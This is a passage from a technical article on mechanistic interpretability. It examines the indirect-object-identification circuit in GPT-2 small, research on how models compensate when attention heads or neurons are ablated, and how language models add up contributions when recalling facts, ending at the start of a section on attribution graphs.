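The circuit alone kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, so choosing by faithfulness alone would mean preferring it, even though it leaves out half the heads. It had 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers and fewer heads for detecting the repeat.

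The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, then compares how well the two perform. If the circuit contains everything relevant, they should do about equally well whichever heads are removed. The full circuit and the model did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class. The 13-head circuit did much worse than the model on these removals because it lacks the heads that take over for the missing ones. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets that would widen the gap between the full circuit and the model, adding one head at a time. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. One of the sets they found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Such mixtures are hard to interpret, so the test shows that the circuit is incomplete but doesn't identify what is missing.

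Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least some situation. Each head met this requirement by changing the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value, which is a lenient threshold. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely pass. When all the name movers and negative heads are gone, removing either one lowers the difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" did raise the share of prompts on which the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary", from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while an extra sentence about "John" lowered it to 0.4 percent. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

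### A single layer can do the task

GPT-2 small uses a sequence of heads to pick the right name, but the task doesn't require one. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with six names and no other words. Each prompt gives two names, repeats one of them, and ends in a marker, where the model must predict the other name. The models had no MLP layers or normalisation.

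With a single head, the model split its prediction evenly between the two names. With two heads in one layer it was always right. One head mostly raised both names, and the other mostly raised the right name and lowered the wrong one. In the sum, the wrong name cancels:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The second head also raises the scores of both names a little, so the two heads' roles overlap slightly. But neither head uses the other's output, so they work as parallel paths that add up to an answer neither head gives alone.

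Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and this one did use composition. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries eliminated all of the accuracy, and removing it from the values eliminated 93 percent. The same task can therefore produce either arrangement, depending on the layers and heads available. All 60 possible sequences were in the training data, so the perfect score doesn't show that either model would work on new combinations.

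Adhikari suggests that large models use more complicated circuits because they learn many tasks at once. GPT-2 small fits this explanation, since its name circuit seems to be built largely from heads that are also useful outside this task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among its five strongest induction heads.

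### Different prompts, different signals

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used a different, feature-level method and found many of the same heads. It also found differences between prompts that name "John" first and prompts that name "Mary" first. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both kinds of prompt.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied such differences by tracing circuits prompt by prompt. For each important head, their method finds the earlier components whose outputs made the head attend where it did, then repeats the search for those components. They built 3,000 prompts, traced a circuit for each one the model answered correctly, and grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared.

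In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the names. Name mover head 9.9 appears in both but receives very different input. If the right name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 detects that mark. If it comes first, the mark doesn't help, and 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions from example texts, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive.

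The grouping differed in other models. In Pythia-160M the circuits grouped more by the wording of the sentence than by the order of the names. One wording, "were commuting to the station", contains an extra "to", and the circuit for it used an additional head on that word. In Gemma-2 2B the circuits didn't group cleanly by either wording or order.

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches on the same kind of token. Yet connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and a core that most of the circuits shared kept at least 99 percent of their performance. The groups in GPT-2 small follow the order of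 the names so closely that they are unlikely to be chance. To show that they are separate mechanisms, someone would have to run the circuit from one group on prompts from the other and see it fail.

### The same task in other models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the circuit in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same, and it was similar across model sizes. In models of every size, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. The heads that lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small have counterparts in Pythia that help with the task by lowering the wrong name's score.

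Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found much less agreement among three models with about a billion active parameters. One of them, OLMoE, sends each token through only 8 of its 64 expert blocks. Xu selected heads whose attention matched a class from the original circuit, removed them as a group, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
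|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with nothing removed | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads removed | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads removed | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five name movers removed | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Top five S-Inhibition heads removed | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The procedure carries over to new models but the circuit does not, because a different class of heads matters most in each model. Removing Pythia's previous-token heads didn't just damage the model in general, since its accuracy at comparing years was unaffected. The evidence for OLMo's name movers is weaker, because removing five random heads from the same layers lowered performance by an average of 10 points.

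The other classes in the table may still be important. Pythia's accuracy didn't fall when its top five name movers were removed, and it fell 33 points without the S-Inhibition heads. Without both, it fell 53 points, and the logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47. OLMoE's accuracy hardly changed without its S-Inhibition heads, but its logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, where removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent. By Xu's measure, those name movers would look unimportant too. This may reconcile Xu's results with those of Tigges and colleagues, because models can share the same kinds of head and still differ in which ones are indispensable.

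Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task, since it ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57 percent of prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 percent on very similar sentences, and Xu doesn't explain the conflict. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy in another run.

### The three tests

The order of the stages matters in GPT-2 small because the name movers depend on the earlier S-Inhibition heads to direct their attention. When the S-Inhibition heads send reversed signals, the name movers still copy a name, but it is the wrong one. The evidence is weaker for the first connections in the sequence. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head's output comes to serve as a pointer.

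The figures they published for the minimality test also allow a check of additivity between stages. They removed whole classes of heads from the circuit, with all heads outside it already replaced by their averages:

| Class removed | Logit difference left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | |
| Previous-token | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | 2.02 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| S-Inhibition | 0.24 | 2.38 |

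The four losses sum to 7.36, almost three times what the intact circuit had to lose, which is the pattern a chain produces. (The 2.62 doesn't match the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness test, but using 3.10 gives about the same ratio.)

Within a stage, the heads' separate effects come much closer to adding up to their combined effect. With all four S-Inhibition heads removed, restoring each one alone recovers 0.77, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.19. These sum to 2.26, compared with 2.38 when all four are restored together. The three duplicate-token heads overlap more. Restoring each one alone recovers a total of 2.81, although only 2.02 was missing. The two signals from the S-Inhibition heads are also nearly additive. Reversing the position signal causes a drop of 4.54 and reversing the name signal causes a drop of 1.78. These sum to 6.32, compared with a measured drop of 6.71 when both are reversed.

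Redundancy is greatest in the circuit's last stage, where backup heads take over when name mover heads are removed. The S-Inhibition stage has no comparable backup. Removing a whole class of heads affected the circuit and the full model about equally, so the full model must also lose most of its preference for the right name without its four S-Inhibition heads.

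## How models compensate when a component is removed

The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, but removing all three reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 5 percent. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Its size is a component's direct contribution to a logit minus the drop in that logit when the component is removed.

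Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 6 logits on the Colosseum prompt, and one head directly adds 3 of them. If nothing else changed, removing the head would leave a lead of 3. A researcher removes it and measures a lead of 5. The lead fell by 1 instead of 3, so self-repair is 2 logits.

When a head is removed, the model's weights stay the same and each later component computes its output from the residual stream by the same rule as before, so compensation doesn't mean that the model has detected damage. Researchers disagree about what those later components were doing while the head still worked. They may have been nearly idle and begun to help once it was gone, or they may have been counteracting the head and then done so less once it was gone. Only the first possibility would give the model another route to the answer, so which one is right matters to the description of the model as an ensemble.

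### The Hydra effect, copy suppression and neurons that stop erasing

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, recalls facts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt from the same task, another layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. Each ablation affected only a small number of later layers. They also found late MLP layers that lower the logit of whichever token ranks highest. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at every training step, might encourage backup components, but these effects appeared in models trained without it, so it can't be the whole cause.

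In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. They found that when earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. Removing those components also lowers the logit, but the head then suppresses the token less, which offsets part of the drop.

Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, does the same thing one layer later. If 10.7 has already lowered a token's logit, there is less for 11.10 to suppress, so 11.10 often suppresses more when a researcher removes 10.7. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss passes through 11.10. Some Pythia models show the same behaviour, but more weakly.

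In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed heads by replacing their outputs with those they produced on unrelated text. They credited part of the repair to the final normalisation. Suppose the component outputs favour "Rome" by 12 and normalisation divides by 2, for a lead of 6. With the same divisor, removing a head that supplied half of the 12 would leave a lead of 3. But the residual stream is now smaller, and if the divisor falls to 1.8, the lead is 3.3. The model appears to have repaired 0.3 of the lead, even though none of the remaining components changed its output.

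Rushing and Nanda attributed another part of self-repair to a few neurons in late MLP layers that normally erase some of what an earlier head wrote. Suppose the head adds 2 to a token's logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.8, for a net gain of 1.2. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to erase, so the logit falls by 1.2 instead of the 2 expected from direct logit attribution. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

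### Why one ablation can't separate the explanations

In both arrangements below, head A directly contributes 3 logits of a 6-logit lead. In one, head B is a spare that writes nothing while A works and adds 2 logits when A is removed. In the other, B subtracts 2 logits in response to A and writes nothing when A is removed. Other components supply the rest of the lead. All the numbers are invented, and those below show the lead after each intervention.

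| Intervention | B is a spare | B opposes A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Remove A | 5 | 5 |
| Remove A and hold B at its usual output | 3 | 3 |
| Remove B | 6 | 8 |
| Remove both | 3 | 5 |

The usual experiment removes A, and it gives the same result for both arrangements. The obvious follow-up also removes A but holds B at its usual output, to check that B is responsible for the repair. This gives the same result for both arrangements too. A researcher has to remove B while A still works, or remove both A and B, to find out which arrangement the model has.

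Researchers found most compensating components by removing another component and noting what changed. This method picks out components that change, but it doesn't show whether they were idle before. It also leaves out the effects of partly weakening a component. A backup component that switches on at some threshold can therefore give the same results, before and after removal, as one that was already counteracting the removed component and does so less as that component weakens.

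### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most self-repair is opposition that was already present before a component was removed. To test this, they gradually weakened a component's signal and measured how later components responded at each step.

In this task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. For example, "The Colosseum is in Rome" might be paired with "The Colosseum is in Paris". The score is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. The components studied are directions, meaning single units such as an MLP neuron or one output channel of a head.

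Take a neuron with an activation of 10 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. The midpoint, 7, carries no information about which statement is true. Ahmad and colleagues define the dose λ so that it is 1 when the neuron has its normal value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it has its partner's value. For any value v that a researcher gives the neuron,

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the neuron's own.

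On this scale, a standard ablation applies a dose λ that the experimenter did not choose. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 7 / (−6), or about −2.3, which pushes it much further toward "false" than a real false statement would. Setting it to zero on the false partner gives +2.3, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the reference texts are balanced, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0, and in one case its magnitude was 5.1.

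To measure what a later direction contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues set the earlier neuron to that dose, give the later direction the activation it would have on the partner statement under the mirrored dose, and record how far the verdict margin falls. They found that this contribution, E, follows roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the direction contributes when the earlier neuron carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that neuron. Suppose own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5:

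| Dose λ | Signal from the earlier neuron | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 |
| 0 | None | −0.5 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.5 + 1.5 = +1.0 |

In the intact model, this direction lowers the right verdict's margin by 2. An ablation that reaches 0 would show a rise of 1.5, which looks like repair even though the direction has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay. A relay passes the signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens. The curve for a spare that switches on at a threshold would stay flat near λ = 1 and then bend.

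### Four models and 81 directions

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly support the right verdict. They then used the weights alone to pick out other directions whose output raises or lowers the scores of words for truth or falsehood. Of these directions, 81 come after a core neuron and so can respond to it.

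| Model | Core neurons | Core's share of the effect | Directions that follow the law | Counterweights | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 11 | 8 |
| All | | | 68 of 81 | 52 | 16 |

The core's share is large for one or two neurons, but it measures the loss when their signal is fully reversed. If the margin falls linearly between λ = 1 and λ = −1, setting the signal to zero would reduce the margin by about half as much, around 27 percent. Most of the margin would then come from other parts of these models.

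A direction counted as following the law if its slope γ was reliably different from zero, so the count of 68 measures how many directions respond to the core and gives little information about how straight their responses are. Ahmad and colleagues tested straightness separately by fitting each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measuring the response at ½ and −½. The lines missed by a median of 9 percent of each direction's range and explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. A quadratic fit through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error. The response is smooth and nearly linear, with a slight bend. Past full reversal it levels off, and the line no longer fits most directions.

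Standing opposition would produce a smooth response with no threshold. The weights also suggest standing opposition. The more closely a direction's input weights align with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with the direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as with the slope.

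Counterweights matter far more in some models than in others. The table gives the contribution of one prominent counterweight per model, summed over true and false statements.

| Model | Normal signal (λ = 1) | Reversed (λ = −1) | Far past reversal (λ = −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

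In Llama, reversing the core causes a loss of 4.1 logits on the same scale, so a shift of 0.14 in its best counterweight makes up for very little of it. In Gemma, this one neuron recovered 17 percent of the loss from the reversal on true statements and 25 percent on false ones. Within the range of doses that natural text produces, the Qwen neuron opposes the right verdict less but never supports it.

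Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three counterweights they examined. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a neuron's value with its partner's doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

The experiment covers one main task, measured at one answer position. It also tests only directions chosen for their links to words about truth, so it can't show how much of a model's total self-repair comes from counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues concede that a component that doesn't respond in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would be a true spare, and that their results don't rule out such components elsewhere.

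### The backup heads on the same scale

They ran a smaller test on the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the partner prompts swapped the two names. Ten of the heads they considered are in later layers, where the swap can affect them. Seven of these follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has by far the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13.

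Of the other three heads, backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. The response of 11.10 was curved when Ahmad and colleagues controlled only the core. When they also controlled 10.7, it became nearly linear and almost four times as steep. This fits the account in *Copy Suppression*, in which 11.10 responds to whatever 10.7 leaves unsuppressed.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a response that was already active. This is well supported for head 10.7, which lowers the right name's score in the intact model and lowers it less without the name movers. For the backup heads, it depends on what "counterweight" means, because the definition counts any head with a negative slope. A head with E = 0.3 − 0.1λ contributes 0.2 normally, 0.3 with the core neutral and 0.4 with the core reversed. It counts as a counterweight even though it supports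 the right name in all three cases.

The backup heads seem to be of this kind. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these eight heads directly contributed to the correct name's lead. Together the heads already added 0.57 logits while the three name movers were intact, and they added about three times as much, 1.68 logits, after all three were removed.

### Finding the heads that matter only after a removal

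Gong and colleagues set out to find spare heads without knowing in advance which heads they were. Ablating heads one at a time misses spares. Gong and colleagues also prove that if a spare is perfectly idle, there may be no measurement of it in the intact model that distinguishes it from a head that never matters.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice:

1. Remove the head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
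2. Remove the main heads, which here are the three name movers.
3. Remove the candidate as well and measure how much the output changes from step 2.
4. Subtract the first change from the second. A large positive score means that the head matters more once the main heads are gone.

The method measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its original probability, so it doesn't require the right answer as an input. It would give the spare in the invented table a positive score, since removing the spare doesn't change the lead when A is present but changes it by 2 when A is absent. The opposing component would get a negative score, because removing it has a smaller effect after A is gone.

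Gong and colleagues scored the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how well the scores picked out the eight known backup heads. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.60 |
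| Best other method using only the intact model | 0.67 |
| Best method using only the model without its name movers | 0.77 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 |

This is a large improvement, but the test favours the method because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and looking for heads that then contributed more. A ranking based directly on that change scores even higher, at 0.97, although computing it requires knowing the two names. The controls are better evidence. Removing other sets of three heads instead, matched for depth and for the damage they cause, lowered the AUC to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.98, so normalisation doesn't create the pattern.

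Removing the name movers lowered the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29 on these prompts. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together lowered it 1.9 times as much as the separate removals would suggest. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at their usual outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57, and holding the eight top-ranked heads at theirs reduced it by 0.90. Doing this to eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. These tests establish that the heads' extra output sustains the answer. They can't show whether the heads were spares or opponents before the removal, for the reason illustrated in the invented table.

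The method also helps complete a circuit. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and a circuit without backups, and the two responses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced the gap to 0.24.

The results are weaker outside this circuit. The score agreed with a direct measure of each head's repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method to complete circuits of induction heads in eight other models. The heads it added did better than random heads in all eight models, and better than the next-strongest induction heads in five.

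### Repair at different model sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured released opposition and added support separately, again on the task of picking the right name. They removed retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, and divided the repair into three amounts:

loss at the output = direct contribution removed − release − backup − normalisation

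Release is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract. Backup is the net change in what every other remaining head and MLP layer writes. Both contributed to repair in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Removing its ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair: 0.32 from release, 0.51 from backup and 0.14 from normalisation.

The comparison across sizes used six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The damage was adjusted so that each model lost a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. All columns except the first and last are in logits.

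| Parameters | Contribution removed | Release | Backup | Normalisation | Loss at the output | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

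The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and ended up slightly ahead of where they started, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. The way models repair the damage follows size less closely. Release accounts for most of the repair at 410 million parameters but none at 1 billion, where a single backup head supplies at least 90 percent of the positive response from attention heads.

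When a model compensates by suppressing the right answer less, it can regain only what suppression was subtracting. In the intact 410M model, the two copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the right name's lead, a quarter of its final size. At 12B they subtract 0.2, about 5 percent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models build up too large a lead in the middle layers, which suppression then corrects. The lead does peak before the last layer in the four smaller models but not in the two largest. However, no early peak appears at any size when the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

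The fall in backup is harder to interpret because the column is a net figure. At 12B, the attention heads' net response was only 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 of the responding heads from adjusting, the loss grew by 0.30. The larger model does have heads that help. Other changes may be cancelling much of what those heads add, but nobody has tested this yet.

Another of their experiments bears on whether backup and release have the same cause. They left the retrieval heads' output in the stream but hid it from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected of heads that read this signal directly. The selected backup heads, which had contributed more after full removal, hardly changed or contributed slightly less, so they seem to respond to some wider change in the model. This is compatible with the dose law, which measures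 a head's response over every route, but not with the idea that each backup head simply reads the main heads' output and counteracts it.

Repair also declined with size when Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55 percent at 410 million parameters to 91 percent at 12 billion, with some variation in between. In the separate OPT family, it rose from 41 percent at 125 million parameters to 98 percent at 6.7 billion. When Gupta and colleagues switched off half of all heads at random, repair showed no steady trend with size. All these results come from one task and one trained model at each size, so some of the differences may come from the particular models rather than their size.

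### What repair implies for the ensemble description

Neither explanation covers every case. Head 10.7 and most of the counterweights in the true-or-false task are better described as opposition that weakens, while the backup heads in GPT-2 small and whatever does the repairing in Pythia 1B are better described as support that grows. The dose law can describe both, since a slope measures how a component responds, regardless of whether it was supporting or opposing the output.

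The increase in the backup heads' contribution after the main route is removed partly supports the ensemble description, because it shows that the model has another route to the answer. But the ensemble description is about ordinary predictions, and a route that contributes little until something breaks adds little to those. The backup route is also not independent of the main one, because the size of its contribution depends on whether the main route is working. The backup heads' 0.57 logits in the intact model therefore count as parallel support, but the further 1.11 logits they add after the removal do not.

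Released opposition is even weaker evidence for parallel paths. In the invented example, A's direct path adds 3 and its path through B subtracts 2. Removing A deletes both paths and lowers the total by 1. The model still works because A's net effect was small, and no other path has taken over. B also needs A's output to oppose it, so a later component depends on an earlier one, as in a circuit.

The additivity test fails in the same direction for the spare and the opponent. With the spare, the separate removals lower performance by 1 and 0, and removing both components lowers it by 3. With the opponent, removing the first component lowers performance by 1, removing the opponent raises it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 1. A joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops therefore doesn't establish that a model has spare paths, unless the researcher also knows how removing the second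 component alone affects performance.

In a sum of truly independent components, removing one takes away exactly what it wrote, and the others don't compensate. By that standard, Pythia 12B is closer to an ensemble than Pythia 410M, because it lost 0.58 of the 0.85 logits removed, while Pythia 410M lost none. The smaller model is more robust, mostly because of two heads that had been suppressing the answer.

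## Recalling facts in one step and in two

In the name task, the answer is already in the prompt, but "The Colosseum is in the country of" doesn't contain "Italy", so the model has to get the answer from its weights. When the answer takes one fact to recall, several largely separate contributions seem to add up to it. When the answer depends on another fact, as with the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers have found both a two-step route and a shortcut in the same prediction.

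### The answer that subject and relation both support

The Colosseum prompt has a subject, "The Colosseum", and a relation, "is in the country of". Earlier research had found that early MLP layers look up facts about the subject and write them into the stream at the subject's last token. The relation can't influence this step because it comes after the subject, and a position can't read from later ones.

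Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B gets from these facts to the one that answers the prompt. They wrote their prompts by hand and kept those where the right answer had one of the ten highest logits. For each prompt they also tracked two sets of wrong answers: other attributes of the subject, such as "Rome", and other answers that fit the relation, such as "Spain".

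They used direct logit attribution, but split each head's contribution by the positions it reads from, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "Colosseum" and 0.3 to "country". With full attention, "Colosseum" would add 3 to the logit for "Italy" and "country" would add 2. The subject then adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the relation adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

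They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read the subject and raise its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads read the relation and raise many answers that fit it, without favouring the right one. Head 13.31 does this for both sports and countries.
- Mixed heads read both and do both jobs.
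- MLP layers at the last token raise many answers that fit the relation, over a wider range than any single head.

A head counts as a subject head if, on average over prompts with the same relation, the subject supplies more than ten times as much of the head's contribution to the right answer as the relation does. In a relation head, the relation supplies more than ten times as much as the subject. Mixed heads are in between.

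The logits in this example are invented:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mixed heads, from the subject | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed heads, from the relation | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The subject's contributions alone favour "Rome", and the relation's, including those of the MLP layers, favour "Spain". "Italy" has the highest total because both add to its score. Its lead of 2 over "Spain" and 3 over "Rome" makes it about 7 and 20 times as likely, respectively.

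A researcher's findings depend on which rival they compare with "Italy". Without the relation's contributions, the lead of "Italy" over "Spain" would grow from 2 to 3, so the contributions would look harmful in that comparison. But "Rome" would overtake "Italy" by 0.5, so they would look helpful in a comparison with "Rome". Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of the work on the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which compared only the two names.

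They call a computation additive if several components independently raise the right answer, differ in which other answers they raise, and have a sum that boosts the right answer even when some of them raise another answer more. In their toy example, a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the logit for "false" is fixed at 1.5. The difference between the two logits is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for 12, which the model classes as divisible, and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for 4 and 9, which it classes as not divisible.

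Their definition concerns direct contributions, so meeting it doesn't mean passing the additivity test. Its key requirement is that the contributions are made "independently", and there is good evidence that relation heads meet it. Their outputs change little from one subject to another, and patching the strongest of them didn't lower performance on average.

The evidence for the other heads is less clear. Where a subject head attends sometimes depends on the relation. Mixed heads often read information that favours the right answer from the relation's tokens, because information about the subject has already moved to those tokens. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

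Explanations for why a model would work this way are speculative. Adding up several shallow circuits may be easier because it takes fewer steps of composition than one precise lookup. The softmax also exaggerates differences between logits, so giving some support to wrong answers may do little harm.

A later experiment separated the content of an answer from its language. Gemma-2 2B continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which is Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", with "baloncesto". In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal values, the model continued in English but stayed on the subject, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The content and the language of the answer therefore come from at least partly separate routes. The experiment used only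 one prompt, though, and didn't measure whether the two effects add together.

### How an attribution graph is built

The most detailed account of two-step recall comes from an attribution graph, which maps the features that drove one another and the final logits on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build one:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. It stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. The training penalises both inaccurate imitation and having many features active at once.
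2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation. Both stay fixed from then on.
3. They add the transcoder's error back into the rewritten model, as Turner, Wu and Batson did, with a separate error node for each layer and position.
4. They calculate the strength of the edge, or direct connection, between each pair of nodes. The nodes are the input tokens, active features, errors and output logits.
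5. They remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and sacrifice about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

The error nodes are necessary because the imitation is far from perfect. When the best transcoder replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model without correction, the model produced the same top token as the original on only half of the prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident.

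An edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A = a × w

where a is how active s is and w is the weight of the connection. The weight adds up every linear route between the two, through attention heads and through the stream itself. One arrow in a graph can therefore stand for several heads working in parallel.

With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Its activation doesn't equal that sum, because the feature has a threshold and, like an MLP neuron, may need two inputs at once to activate. An attribution graph therefore includes both addition at each feature and a sequence of steps from one feature to the next. Like the path expansion for two attention layers, it leaves out why heads attend where they do. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added this to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature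 Interactions*.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

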